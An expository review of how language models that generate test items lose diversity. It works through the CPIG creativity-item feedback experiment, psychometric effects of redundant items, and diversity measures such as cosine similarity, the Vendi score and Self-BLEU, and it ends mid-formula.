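# Do language models that write test items converge on a few similar scenarios? Diversity loss and how it is measured

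## Item generators and what it means for their output to collapse

Automatic item generation is the use of software to write test questions and questionnaire statements. The idea dates from the 1970s. For most of its history, a specialist wrote one question as a template, and a program varied the names and numbers in it. Language models, which learn from large bodies of text to predict the next word, removed the need for a template. A developer can now describe what a test should measure and get back thousands of questions. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 65,735 items for American school English, produced in three weeks.

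One advantage of templates was that the developer knew which questions were variants of each other, because they came from the same template. Items written by a language model carry no such label, and two items from separate runs may be the same idea in different words.

An item is one unit of a test or evaluation, such as an exam question, a statement to agree or disagree with, or a scenario to respond to. An item generator is a language model together with its prompt and filters, which a developer runs repeatedly to produce items. An item pool is all the items a generator has produced, before or after filtering.

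"I am the life of the party" is an item from the International Personality Item Pool, a public collection of questionnaire statements. People rate how well it describes them, and researchers read agreement as a sign of extraversion. *Transformer-Based Deep Neural Language Modeling for Construct-Specific Automatic Item Generation* (Hommel, Wollang and colleagues, 2021) uses the item to show why templates fail for personality tests. No single word in it describes extraverted behaviour, and few nouns could sensibly replace "party".

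Items in a test of creative problem-solving are much longer. *The creative psychometric item generator* (Laverghetta, Luchini and colleagues, 2024) presents CPIG, a generator of creativity items, for which a Llama-2 model wrote the following scenario. A gardener called Noah and his wife Lily tend a community garden. A new family, the Smiths, has been stealing the plants and selling them at the farmers' market. The couple want to avoid a confrontation, and the teacher they might ask for help is a close friend of the Smiths. The test taker proposes a solution, and the score depends on how original it is.

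### From prompt to pool

A typical generator works in five steps: prompting, sampling, filtering, scoring and selection. The prompt states what the item should measure, in what format and for whom. It often includes exemplars, which are items for the model to follow. In *Using Generative AI for Item Development* (2025), Cheban-Gore, Belwalkar and Curnow advise developers to specify the difficulty and the purpose of the test as well. They gave GPT-4 an extensive prompt and wanted only 45 items per trait, but they still found redundant items in their review.

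Given the prompt, the model writes the item one word (strictly, one word fragment) at a time. At each step it assigns a score z to every candidate and draws one at random, with probability

p(i) = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

where τ is the temperature. Suppose three candidates have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5 the favourite takes 87%, and at 1.5 it drops to 56%. Low temperatures therefore give conservative, repetitive text, while at high ones the text starts to lose coherence. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic item generation for personality situational judgment tests with large language models*, compared several settings on GPT-4 and preferred 1.0, though with only seven items per condition. Hommel and colleagues mixed 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1 to make their pool more varied.

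Raising the temperature makes each word choice more random, but it doesn't steer the model away from items it has already written. Unless the developer includes earlier items in the prompt, every run is an independent draw from the same distribution. If a generator has a 5% chance of producing a story about stolen plants, a hundred runs will yield about five such stories.

Filters then discard unusable output. Hommel and colleagues started with 1,360 statements from GPT-2, an early language model they had trained further on existing personality items. They dropped 164 statements that were nearly identical to a training item, then removed duplicates and items with more than one trait label, which left 283. Two expert judges both accepted 151 of these as valid.

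Scoring and selection come last. A human or a second model grades each surviving item, and the developer keeps the best. Some generators also return graded items to the prompt. In the system of Chen and colleagues, each prompt contains three accepted items and three rejected ones with the evaluator's diagnosis attached, and 97.8% of the 9,074 items in the final run passed. The evaluator is itself a language model, and when three other models judged a sample of the items, their accept-or-reject verdicts agreed with it only weakly (a kappa of about 0.13, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). More importantly, the evaluator grades each item on its own. The system spreads its items over 755 curriculum standards, which forces some variety in what they test, but the pass rate does not measure whether many of the passages tell the same story.

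### Similarity as an angle

Finding overlap in a large pool requires a number for how alike two texts are. The usual route is an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meaning get similar lists. Each list defines an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such arrows:

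cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, and the denominator is the product of the two arrows' lengths. If A = (4, 3) and B = (3, 4), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24 and both arrows have length 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. For A and C = (−3, 4), the numerator is −12 + 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0 and the arrows are at right angles. Doubling every number in A would not change these similarities, because they depend only on the arrows' directions.

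Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and vary in quality, so the cosine similarity between two items depends partly on the embedding model. *Rethinking psychometrics through LLMs* tests whether questionnaire items with similar embeddings also get similar answers from people. With the best embedding model, the correlation between the two kinds of similarity was 0.77 on a 42-item questionnaire about depression, anxiety and stress and 0.67 on a 50-item personality questionnaire. With BERT, an older model that psychologists still use for this purpose, the correlations were 0.50 and 0.20.

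### What "collapse" can refer to

Diversity collapse is a marked fall in the variety of a model's outputs, whatever the cause. The term covers at least four situations, and a remedy for one may not fix the others.

The simplest is the verbatim repeat, the same text twice. A program finds these by comparing strings, and deleting them costs nothing.

Near-duplicates are harder to catch because their wording differs, even though they are so close to another item that they add almost nothing to the pool. Hommel and colleagues checked generated items against their training items, scoring similarity by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into the other. An exact match scored 1, and they rejected anything at 0.90 or above. "I like to be the center of attention" scored 0.95 against the same sentence with "love" and was rejected. "I am easily angered" scored 0.85 against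 "I am easily annoyed" and was kept, though most readers would call both pairs near-duplicates.

A pool can also hold many items on one theme without any two being near-duplicates. In another CPIG scenario, a character named Noah works for a gardening company, and a new customer named Lily keeps demanding extra work. He considers going to his manager but fears it could backfire. Almost every sentence differs from the story of the stolen plants, but both stories have a newcomer who causes trouble, a gardener reluctant to confront anyone, and an authority figure who may make things worse. Both prompts used the same word list, so the shared names and gardening setting are weak evidence of convergence, but the list did not prescribe the plot.

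Finally, different models may tend to produce the same scenarios. If they do, a developer who adds a second company's model to widen the pool of items gains little. Each model's output could look reasonably varied on its own, so the developer would see the overlap only by comparing the two.

All four need a baseline to show that diversity has fallen. Twenty scenarios about conflict at work resemble one another because the prompt asked for conflict at work, so it is useful to compare them with, for example, twenty different ideas that answer the same prompt.

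"Model collapse" is a different problem, the degradation of models trained on their own output or that of earlier models. This training changes the model's parameters, and over successive rounds rare content disappears and the output drifts away from the original human text. A generator that copies its best items back into its prompt also reuses its own output, but its parameters stay fixed, so removing the exemplars restores the original behaviour.

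### Why redundancy harms a test

Items on the same test have to be similar in some ways, since ten questions on addition must all involve addition. *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis* (Huang, Zhang and Chang, 2026), which proposes a way to score item similarity with a language model, separates targeted content, the knowledge or trait a test is meant to measure, from incidental content, the wording and setting around it. In the paper's example, the sum 2 + 2 becomes a story in which Jackson gets two dollars from his mother and two more from his father. The addition is the targeted content, and the money and parents are incidental. A test in which every sum involves pocket money has a redundancy problem even if its arithmetic is well chosen. The two kinds of content are harder to separate in personality statements, because most of what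 the item measures depends on its wording.

Shared incidental content does statistical damage because the standard models of test scores assume local independence. Write θ for the ability or trait being measured. For two items i and j the assumption is

P(x_i, x_j | θ) = P(x_i | θ) · P(x_j | θ)

In words, once a person's level of the trait is known, their answer to one item gives no further information about their answer to the other. Two pocket-money sums violate this if some children find stories about money confusing. Those children will tend to miss both sums for a reason unrelated to addition, so errors on the two items correlate. Psychometricians call this violation local dependence.

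It typically makes a test look better than it is, and *Application of the Rasch measurement model in rehabilitation research and practice* lists inflated reliability and spurious extra factors among the consequences. For example, if the answers to five items correlate at 0.3 with one another, Cronbach's alpha, a common index of reliability that rises with the number of items and their average correlation, is 0.68. Adding an exact copy of each item raises alpha to 0.86 if people answer the copies identically, although the ten answers contain no more information than the original five.

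The problem predates language models. *Unpacking the impact of chronic pain* reports on a nine-item scale with one question about pain interfering with "work around the home" and another about "household chores". The first item's slope, which measures how strongly an item reflects the trait, was 7.2, far above the rest. The researchers traced this figure to local dependence between the two questions and removed the first item, even though its slope made it look like the best on the scale.

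Hommel and colleagues found local dependence in generated items, meaning that answers to some items remained correlated after the underlying trait was accounted for. For each of five personality traits, they randomly drew five machine-written statements that both judges had accepted, and they gave the statements to 220 people. For agreeableness, a model with a single underlying trait fitted the answers badly. The comparative fit index, where 0.95 or more counts as good, was 0.80, and the root mean square error of approximation, which should be near zero, was 0.27. The human-written agreeableness scale had values of 0.96 and 0.17. The researchers attributed the misfit to these leftover correlations, called correlated residuals, in two pairs of statements with similar meanings: "I care a lot about others" with "I am not a nice person", and "I am easily angered" with "I am not easily offended".

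This is one scale out of five, and the explanation was proposed after the results were known. The machine-written scales for conscientiousness and extraversion fitted better than the human ones. Still, the judges had approved each agreeableness item individually, and the fault appeared only when the items were considered together, so item-by-item review could not catch it.

Redundant items may also be weaker. In *Shortening Psychological Scales*, Kilmen and Bulut (2025) analyzed how 10,798 American adults aged 18 to 30 answered a human-written questionnaire about close relationships, which has 18 items on anxiety and 18 on avoidance. For each item, they computed the mean cosine similarity between its BERT embedding and those of the other items on the same subscale. They then correlated this mean with the item's discrimination, which is how sharply it separates people with more of the trait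 from people with less. On the anxiety subscale the correlation was −0.546, so items more similar to the rest tended to discriminate less well. On the avoidance subscale it was close to zero (0.036).

Later work tends to cite only the first number. Huang and colleagues, for example, present the negative correlation without mentioning that it held on only one of the two subscales. Kilmen and Bulut suspect that the difference comes from the reverse-scored items, which make up half of the avoidance subscale and which they had to reword before computing similarities. They may be right, but 18 items is also very few, and a rough 95% interval around −0.546 runs from about −0.1 to −0.8. On the pain scale, a near-duplicate had the highest discrimination of any item, and for a bad reason. I don't expect a single rule to link similarity and discrimination. Kilmen and Bulut's more practical result is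 that redundant items could be dropped. Scores from only the nine least similar items of each subscale correlated at 0.964 and 0.982 with those from the full subscales.

Repetition also affects test takers. Someone who has found a clever way to deal with one thieving neighbour can reuse it when a similar scenario appears, and the second score then reflects practice more than creativity. Others get bored and stop trying. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research for both practice effects and fatigue, and consider the risk greatest in adaptive tests, where an algorithm picks each question for its statistical value, regardless of the previous question's topic.

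### The question about selection

Selecting items for quality could make redundancy worse in two ways. The highest-scoring items may be alike, so keeping only the best would mean keeping one cluster. If the developer then adds these items to the prompt as examples, the model may imitate them and produce a narrower pool in the next round. But high scores could just as well be spread across many themes, and varied examples might widen the output.

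Laverghetta and colleagues ask whether generators "converge onto a few similar yet high-quality scenarios". A fair test of whether selecting for quality shrinks the set of distinct items has to hold the total number of items constant, since any cut from a thousand items to a hundred loses distinct ones. The test compares the highest-scoring items with an equally large random draw from the same pool. For generators with feedback, it compares a pool grown from the best exemplars with an equally large pool grown from random ones.

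## An experiment that feeds the best items back to the generator

CPIG nearly provides this comparison. Laverghetta and colleagues ran it for five rounds and put four items from each round into the prompts for the next. In some runs these exemplars were the items that had drawn the most original answers, and in others they were chosen at random. The random runs serve as a control because they differ only in how the exemplars were chosen.

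Laverghetta and colleagues presented the experiment at a workshop in October 2024, with Llama 2 (in three sizes), Vicuna 1.5 (in two) and Claude 3 Haiku as generators. Newer models have long overtaken all of these, and there seems to be no published rerun on current ones. *AlphaContext* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer generator of creativity scenarios against models as recent as GPT-5.1, but left out CPIG because it writes short items and the newer generator writes long ones. It is hard to say how the results would carry over to current models, because they follow instructions more closely, which could make them better at varying a plot or better at copying an example.

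### One round, step by step

Before the first round, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 50 word lists, each with three names, a place and an activity, such as Mark, Amy, Lucas, a beach and swimming. The researchers requested ten lists at a time to reduce repeats, checked the format by hand and used the same 50 lists in every run. Each prompt gives the generator one list, some guidelines and the example items, and asks for a scenario that uses the listed words. The lists make the task more concrete and are the system's main protection against repetition, because they make each prompt in a round different.

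A round can therefore yield at most 50 items. A program drops any scenario that has fewer than 140 words and punctuation marks combined, or that scores below 45 on Flesch's reading ease (lower scores mean harder text). It also drops scenarios with phrases such as "must decide" or "is torn between", because such phrases tend to present the problem as a choice between two ready-made solutions. Finally, it drops scenarios that lack the fixed closing sentence the generator has to use. If ten attempts with the same word list fail, the program drops that list.

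These rules don't compare items with each other or check that a scenario uses its word list. An exemplar has already passed the readability, length and phrasing checks, so a generator that copies it word for word, without using its word list, will pass them too if it adds the closing sentence.

A language model then simulates test takers by writing 10 to 20 solutions to each surviving scenario. Llama 2 and Vicuna answer their own items, and the smallest Llama 2 answers those written by Claude 3 Haiku. Because a model tends to give similar solutions each time, the researchers tried assigning it a profile. A demographic profile might describe a Hispanic woman who works in real estate, while a psychometric profile consists of questionnaire statements about traits such as tolerance for ambiguity. With either kind of profile, originality scores varied more than with a plain prompt, but less than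 real people's scores.

The scorer is RoBERTa, a small language model that researchers had trained to predict how experts rate the originality of a solution on a five-point scale. On scenarios absent from its training data, its scores correlated at 0.41 with human ratings, so they account for about 17% of the variance in those ratings. CPIG averages the scores of all the solutions to an item, which cancels out much of the random error but doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as a tendency to score long answers too high.

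The experiment uses this average as its measure of item quality. Laverghetta and colleagues hypothesize that a good item lets people be more creative, so its answers should score higher. That is plausible, but a test also has to separate more creative people from less creative ones. A scenario that raises everyone's originality by the same amount would get a high score from CPIG without separating them any better.

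### Three rules for choosing exemplars

The random rule picks four items from the round at random, and the greedy rule picks the four with the highest mean originality. In preliminary trials, Laverghetta and colleagues found that the items chosen by the greedy rule tended to become more similar to each other from round to round, "sometimes drastically". This is the paper's most direct evidence of convergence, but the paper gives no figures for it, and it concerns only the four chosen items, not the whole pool.

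This could happen because all the prompts in a round contain the same four exemplars. Suppose two of them are about theft. A model that imitates its examples will write more stories about theft, and if these score well, three or four of the next exemplars may be about theft. The word lists change the names and the setting but don't constrain the plot.

Random selection removes the preference for high-scoring themes, but with only four exemplars, one theme can still dominate by chance. If half of a 50-item pool is about theft, there is a 5% chance that all four exemplars are about theft and another 5% chance that none are. Feedback can therefore narrow a pool even when items aren't selected for quality.

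The third rule, constraint satisfaction, is a response to the preliminary trials. Let I be the previous set of exemplars, with mean originality I_o and mean pairwise cosine similarity I_v (the average over all pairs in the set). Let η be a candidate set of four items from the current round, with mean originality η_o and mean similarity η_v. The candidate is eligible if it meets two conditions:

η_o > I_o or I_o − η_o ≤ δ_o

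η_v < I_v or η_v − I_v ≤ δ_v

Here δ_o and δ_v are tolerances that the researchers set in advance. The new exemplars can be less original than the old ones by at most δ_o, and more similar to each other than the old ones were by at most δ_v. The conditions simplify to η_o ≥ I_o − δ_o and η_v ≤ I_v + δ_v. A pool of 50 items contains 230,300 possible sets of four. The program searches them all and returns the most original set that meets both conditions.

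The similarity limit is relative to the previous round, so it can rise. Take a tolerance of 0.05, purely for illustration, and a first set of exemplars with a mean similarity of 0.40. The second set may then reach 0.45. If it does, the third may reach 0.50 and the fourth, which goes into the prompts for the last round, 0.55. In general, writing v_t for the mean similarity of the exemplars chosen after round t,

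v_t ≤ v_1 + (t − 1) δ_v

The limit can also fall, since a set with a similarity of 0.30 would lower the next limit to 0.35. But the rule selects the most original eligible set regardless of its similarity, so if the most original sets also have the highest similarity, the selected sets will stay near the limit. Similarity may also start high, because the first round has no earlier exemplars to compare with and uses the greedy rule. Laverghetta and colleagues describe the method as minimizing similarity, but the conditions only slow its growth and are less strict than a fixed ceiling would have been.

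### Whether the items improved

In the greedy and constraint runs, answers to fifth-round items scored higher for originality than answers to first-round items. This was true for every generator, and in some cases the score more than doubled. The increase was statistically significant with both demographic and psychometric profiles.

The two stories about Noah the gardener illustrate the change. In the round-one story, about a demanding customer, the problem is unclear beyond some unspecified extra work. The round-five story, about stolen plants, has a definite problem and more characters with conflicting loyalties, though Laverghetta and colleagues concede that some of its details seem irrelevant.

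The scorer tends to rate longer answers as more original, and language models write much longer answers than people do, often with several solutions in one. Originality scores could therefore rise because later scenarios prompted longer answers, even if the items were no better. To check this, the researchers correlated length with originality in the last round. The correlation was between −0.3 and 0.3 for most models, and the researchers concluded that length does not explain the whole increase.

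That is probably right, but the check is indirect because it measures the correlation within one round, and the concern is about a change between rounds. At a correlation of 0.3, answers that are one standard deviation longer score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on average, so a large increase in length could still account for a fair part of the gain. Comparing first-round and fifth-round answers of the same length would be a better test.

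The human review does not use the scorer. Five annotators with experience in creativity research, joined by two of the paper's authors, rated items from the first and last rounds. The annotators did not know which round an item came from, and each rated between 200 and 245 items. They rated complexity and difficulty on five-point scales. Complexity is the number of demands in the scenario (obstacles, limited resources and anything else a solution could use), and difficulty is how many of those demands compete with each other. The ideal score on both scales was 3, because an item that is too simple needs little creativity and one that is too hard may make people give up.

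Complexity improved, with a much larger share of fifth-round items rated at the ideal level, but difficulty barely changed. Agreement between raters, measured by the intraclass correlation (where 1 is perfect), was 0.52 for complexity and 0.49 for difficulty, which Laverghetta and colleagues call modest and expected for such subjective ratings. The review is decent evidence that the later scenarios were richer, so the originality gain is less likely to be purely an artefact of the scorer. The review doesn't measure redundancy, because the annotators rated items one at a time.

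Laverghetta and colleagues advise against using the items until they have had a more extensive review. The paper still describes the items as just as valid and reliable as human-written ones, which goes beyond its evidence. Its experiments compare generated items with other generated items, and all the answers come from language models rather than human test takers.

Two of the same researchers have since worked with human participants on a different test. In *Automating creativity assessment in engineering design*, Luchini, Beaty and colleagues (2026) used language models to write design problems, such as how to reduce traffic congestion in a very large city. A panel of 40 engineers judged whether the items were clear and valid, 462 engineering students solved them, and 65 experts rated the solutions. The engineers found that 43% of the generated items met the standard for content validity,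 compared with 20% of the expert-written ones. Reliability estimates ranged from 0.92 to 0.95. Originality and effectiveness correlated at 0.73, while the number of ideas a student produced was nearly unrelated to either (−0.11 and −0.04).

These results make it more plausible that a language model can write usable creativity items. They also show that human screening is valuable, since more than half of the generated items failed. They do not validate CPIG's simulated test takers or its feedback loop, because the task and the items were different. High reliability also does not rule out redundancy, because near-duplicate items tend to inflate reliability.

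### Whether the items became more alike

To assess convergence, Laverghetta and colleagues rely mainly on a joint histogram of the fifth-round items, broken down by selection rule. It plots each item's originality against its mean cosine similarity to every other item, computed with the small embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Random selection did worst on both measures, with mostly low-originality items and similarity scores that peaked at the highest level. Greedy selection and constraint satisfaction both produced more original and less similar items. Within those two groups, the more original items were about as similar to the rest of the pool as the less original ones. The researchers concluded that gains in originality "do not come at the expense of more redundant items".

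However, they had first removed every item with a similarity above 0.95 to any other item, to make the histogram more manageable. The histogram therefore leaves out the clearest cases of redundancy. As the paper words it, the rule also removes whole clusters, so if twenty items are copies of each other, all twenty are removed instead of one being kept.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a pool of 50 items contains 20 copies of one highly original scenario and 30 less original scenarios. Apart from the copies, every pair of items has a similarity of 0.3. Each copy then has a mean similarity to the other items of

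(19 × 1 + 30 × 0.3) / 49 = 0.57

while each of the 30 varied items has a mean of 0.3. A plot of the full pool would show that the most original items are by far the most redundant. After the filter, only the 30 varied items remain, all at 0.3, and the plot shows no relationship between originality and similarity.

The joint histogram therefore supports only the conclusion that originality and average similarity were roughly unrelated among items without a near-copy in the pool. This is some evidence against a theme shared by all the high-scoring scenarios, which should have made them more similar on average than the rest, although an average can hide a small cluster. The histogram covers only the fifth round, so "static" here means that similarity stayed level from less original to more original items. It cannot show whether the items in the pool became more alike between the first round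 and the fifth.

Laverghetta and colleagues' first histogram appeared to show that greedy selection gave items less similar to one another than constraint satisfaction did, even though only constraint satisfaction limits similarity. The researchers suspected the filter, so they plotted the similarities between all pairs of last-round items without it. Both rules had produced some pairs with a similarity of 1.0, but greedy selection had produced many more, along with more pairs of low similarity. The greedy pools seem to have been a mixture of varied scenarios and outright copies, and the filter had removed the copies.

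A similarity of 1.0 is surprising for scenarios that should have different names and settings, since even the same plot with new names would normally score slightly lower. Most likely, the generator ignored its word list and copied an exemplar, which the validity rules do not prevent. If so, comparing each new item with the four exemplars would have caught many of the copies. Copying would also be much easier to fix than a model that cannot produce new plots.

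The second plot also has gaps. It doesn't show originality, so readers can't tell directly from it whether the copied scenarios scored high, although copies of greedy exemplars would, since those exemplars are the top scorers of their round. It omits the random runs and the first round. It also counts pairs, which makes it hard to see how many items are redundant. In a pool of 50, twenty copies of one scenario make up 40% of the items but only 190 of the 1,225 pairs, or 16%. Ten scenarios that each appear twice also account for twenty items, but they add only ten identical pairs, less than 1%.

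The conclusion that originality came without extra redundancy is poorly supported for greedy selection. The runs that chose exemplars purely for originality produced many identical pairs, and the plot behind the conclusion left those pairs out. The conclusion is better supported for constraint satisfaction, which also raised originality and, according to Laverghetta and colleagues, eliminated most of the duplicate content. Even a loose limit on the similarity of the exemplars appears to have helped a good deal.

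It is less clear whether selecting for quality caused the repetition. The paper doesn't report a comparison of greedy and random selection on the full pools, which would be the natural test. In the filtered histogram, random selection was more redundant than greedy selection, which is evidence against the idea that picking the best items narrows a pool. But the filter may have favoured greedy selection. If the repetition was mostly exact copies in greedy pools and loosely similar stories in random pools, the filter would have deleted the copies and kept the similar stories.

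The poor results of random selection could also reflect a real effect. Weak scenarios may resemble each other because they are generic. The first-round story about Noah, with its difficult customer and worried employee, would fit almost any workplace. The details that make a scenario richer also set it apart from others, so better items might, up to a point, be more varied.

Copies can also inflate mean originality. If a pool of 50 items has a mean originality of 2.0, replacing 20 average items with copies of an exemplar that scores 3.0 raises the mean to 2.4, although the generator has written nothing new. The share of items with ideal complexity can rise in the same way. Laverghetta and colleagues mention removing near-duplicates only for the joint histogram, so copying may have contributed to both gains. Counting each distinct scenario once would have distinguished better writing from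 repetition of the best item.

### Feedback loops in other settings

Researchers also feed the best outputs back to the model to solve optimization problems, and the evidence there is more recent and more detailed. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 15 language models on eight tasks, including finding short routes between cities, improving prompts and packing items into bins. In each of 30 rounds, a model saw some of the best solutions so far and proposed ten new ones. Two runs for every model and task produced 72,000 candidate solutions.

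The successful models improved in frequent small steps, and their proposals gradually clustered in one region of the solution space. Weaker models kept jumping to distant solutions without improving. The average novelty of a model's solutions did not predict its final result. Novelty made an improvement more likely only when the proposals in that round were already fairly close together.

This fits the preliminary trials of CPIG better than the joint histogram does. Narrowing seems to be part of how a successful feedback loop works. The comparison has limits, because an optimizer needs only one excellent solution, so narrowing can help it find a shorter route, whereas a test developer needs many different good items, and the same narrowing would harm the item pool.

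Choosing examples too narrowly can also hurt optimization. In *MiGrATe* (2025), which presents a method for adapting a model while it searches for a solution, prompts built from only the single best solution did worse than prompts built from the top three. Both finished behind a scheme that evolves separate groups of solutions, called islands, and only occasionally moves solutions between them. The island scheme improved more slowly at first, so CPIG's five rounds may be too few to show a similar benefit.

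The timing of a duplicate filter also matters, because filtering during the experiment stops copies from becoming the next round's exemplars. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite computer programs. On a circle-packing problem, the system did much better when it rejected new programs whose similarity to existing ones exceeded 0.95. Laverghetta and colleagues used the same threshold, but applied it after their experiment to make a plot clearer.

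Wang and colleagues select scenarios for variety as well as score. Their system sorts scenarios into a grid by three properties: how personal or public the problem is, how much factual detail the story contains and how many viewpoints it involves. Each cell keeps only its best scenario, and a new scenario can replace only the one in its own cell. A high-scoring scenario therefore can't replace scenarios of a different style, as it can under greedy selection. The same plot could still fill several cells if the model told it in different ways.

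Removing this stage made the scenarios worse on every measure. For example, a language-model judge preferred the system's scenarios to a reference model's for coherence 81% of the time with the stage and 76% without it. A score for verb variety fell from 96% to 93%. Quality and variety declined together, though varied verbs are a weak sign of varied plots. Unlike CPIG, the system has had a small trial with people. Scores from 36 secondary-school students correlated at 0.38 with an established creativity test, but with so few students, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.06 to 0.63.

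A generator can produce redundant items even without feedback. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) asked GPT-5 mini for five exam questions, cleared the conversation and repeated this 200 times. Of the questions in the last 50 batches, 34% were near-duplicates of questions in the first 50 batches, by a threshold of 0.85. For ideas about sustainable packaging, the figure was 4%. Because the calls were independent, the model was no more repetitive at the end than at the beginning, and later questions had more matches only because there were more earlier questions to match. Lingo and Chhajer nevertheless call the result a progressive loss of diversity.

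Some of the overlap in CPIG's last round was therefore probably there in its first, before any generated item had gone back into a prompt. Plotting the similarities for both rounds would have shown how much the feedback added. A comparison with human-written scenarios would also have been useful. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compared maths problems from six models with human-written ones and found that the embedding similarity of the generated problems was 41% to 112% higher. Without such a baseline, CPIG's plots can rank the selection rules against each other, but they can't show whether the pools with the fewest copies were still more repetitive than a human author's.

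## Measures of how similar a pool of items is

One of the two plots of CPIG's last round shows each item's average similarity to all the others, and the other shows the similarity of every pair. A pool of 100 items has 4,950 pairs, so any single score for the pool leaves out most of the detail, and the common scores leave out different parts of it.

### Averages and nearest neighbours

Let s_ij be the cosine similarity between items i and j in a pool of n items. The most common score is mean pairwise cosine similarity:

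M = [2 / (n(n − 1))] Σ_{i<j} s_ij

M is the expected similarity between two items drawn at random from the pool. It rises when the whole pool shares a theme, but small clusters barely change it because they account for few of the pairs.

Each item's mean similarity to the rest, which CPIG's joint histogram uses, is

m_i = [1 / (n − 1)] Σ_{j≠i} s_ij

The higher an item's m_i, the more typical it is of the pool. An item with a low m_i can still have an exact copy, because in a pool of 100 the copy accounts for only one of the 99 values in the average.

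Nearest-neighbour similarity keeps only the highest of those values:

r_i = max_{j≠i} s_ij

R, the average of r_i over the pool, measures how similar items typically are to their nearest neighbor. Researchers often report 1 − R instead, called the Chamfer distance. R detects duplicates well, but it doesn't measure the size of a cluster, since an item with one copy and an item with fifty copies both score 1. It also reveals little about a broad theme shared by items that are not near-duplicates.

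### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng proposed a score that takes the whole pattern of similarities into account, in *The Vendi Score* (2022). It estimates how many effectively different items a pool holds. The calculation starts with an n × n table of all the similarities, with 1s on the diagonal. Dividing the table by n and computing its eigenvalues gives n numbers, λ_1 to λ_n, that sum to 1. The largest is the share of the embeddings' total squared length that lies along the direction they have most in common. The next is the share along the best remaining direction at right angles to it, and so on. The score is

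V = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

The negated sum is the Shannon entropy of the shares, which measures how evenly they are spread. If all items are identical, one share is 1 and V = 1. If all the embeddings are at right angles to each other, every share is 1/n and V = n.

Two invented pools of 100 items show how this differs from an average. In pool A, every pair has a similarity of 0.40. Pool B consists of ten groups of ten identical items, and items from different groups have a similarity of 0.34. Each item in B therefore has nine partners at 1 and 90 at 0.34, with a mean of

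(9 × 1 + 90 × 0.34) / 99 = 0.40

This is the same as in A, although B holds only ten scenarios.

The largest eigenvalue is 0.406 in both pools. In A, the remaining 0.594 is spread over 99 eigenvalues of 0.006, which gives V = exp(0.366 + 3.039), or about 30. In B, it is spread over nine eigenvalues of 0.066, so V = exp(0.366 + 1.615), or about 7. The table also includes pool C, which has 50 pairs of identical items. Items from different pairs have a similarity of 0.394.

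| Measure | Pool A: 100 different items | Pool B: 10 items, 10 copies each | Pool C: 50 items, 2 copies each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise similarity | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Each item's mean similarity to the rest | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Nearest-neighbour similarity | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vendi score | 30 | 7 | 20 |

Nearest-neighbour similarity separates A from the pools with duplicates, but not B from C. The Vendi score separates all three, but it is not a literal count of distinct scenarios. B has ten scenarios but scores 7 because they have something in common, and a pool of 100 different items on a narrow theme, with every pair at a similarity of 0.70, would also score about 7. A developer who sees only the 7 can't tell whether to delete copies or broaden the theme. Reporting nearest-neighbour similarity as well would distinguish the two cases, since it is 1.00 in B and 0.70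 in the narrow pool.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family with an adjustable order q, modelled on the Hill numbers that ecologists use to count species:

V_q = (Σ λ_i^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The ordinary Vendi score is the limit as the order, q, approaches 1. Lower orders give more weight to small eigenvalues. At q = 0.5, pool A scores 69 and pool B scores 9. At q = 2, they score 5.9 and 4.9. At infinite order, only the largest eigenvalue counts, and both pools score 2.5. A Vendi score is therefore hard to interpret if its order is not reported.

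### Overlap in wording

Older measures compare words instead of embeddings. They work with n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or characters. The simplest is

distinct-n = (number of different n-grams in the pool) / (total number of n-grams in the pool)

Jaccard similarity compares two items. If G_i is the set of n-grams in item i, then

J(i, j) = |G_i ∩ G_j| / |G_i ∪ G_j|

which is the number of n-grams the two items share, divided by the number that occur in either.

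Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, a score that researchers developed to compare machine translations with human ones. For each item, let p_k be the share of its k-grams that also occur in other items. Leaving aside a penalty for short texts, Self-BLEU is the average over all items of

(p_1 · p_2 · … · p_N)^(1/N)

where N is usually 3 or 4. High Jaccard and Self-BLEU values indicate repetition, while a high distinct-n indicates variety.

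"I am easily angered" and "I am easily annoyed" share three of their five different words, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.60. Distinct-1 is 5/8, or 0.63, and Self-BLEU with runs of up to two words is √(3/4 × 2/3), or 0.71. If the second statement is instead "I often lose my temper", which means much the same, the two share only the word "I". Jaccard similarity drops to 0.13, distinct-1 rises to 0.89 and Self-BLEU falls to 0.

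Word-overlap measures therefore catch copies and light edits but miss paraphrases, and they would also miss a familiar plot told in new words. Variety of wording can even rise while variety of meaning falls, as happened in the open model Olmo 3. Counting words is a useful cross-check because the result doesn't depend on an embedding model.

### Length, templates, pool size and the embedding model

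Similarity scores can also change for reasons unrelated to redundancy, such as text length, as Liu and Shu (2026) showed in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*. An earlier study by Liu had found that comments by conservatives on a Reddit forum became more alike after late 2022, relative to the previous trend. To test the measure behind that finding, Liu and Shu cut each of 20,000 comments to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. With embeddings from DeBERTa, a model not trained to compare sentences, mean pairwise similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, an increase eight times the effect Liu had reported.

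Replacing every comment with a random one of about the same length destroyed all information about topic, author and date. The scrambled data still reproduced 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals.

The algebra of the average helps explain this. If every embedding x_i is scaled to length 1, then

M = (‖x_1 + … + x_n‖² − n) / (n(n − 1))

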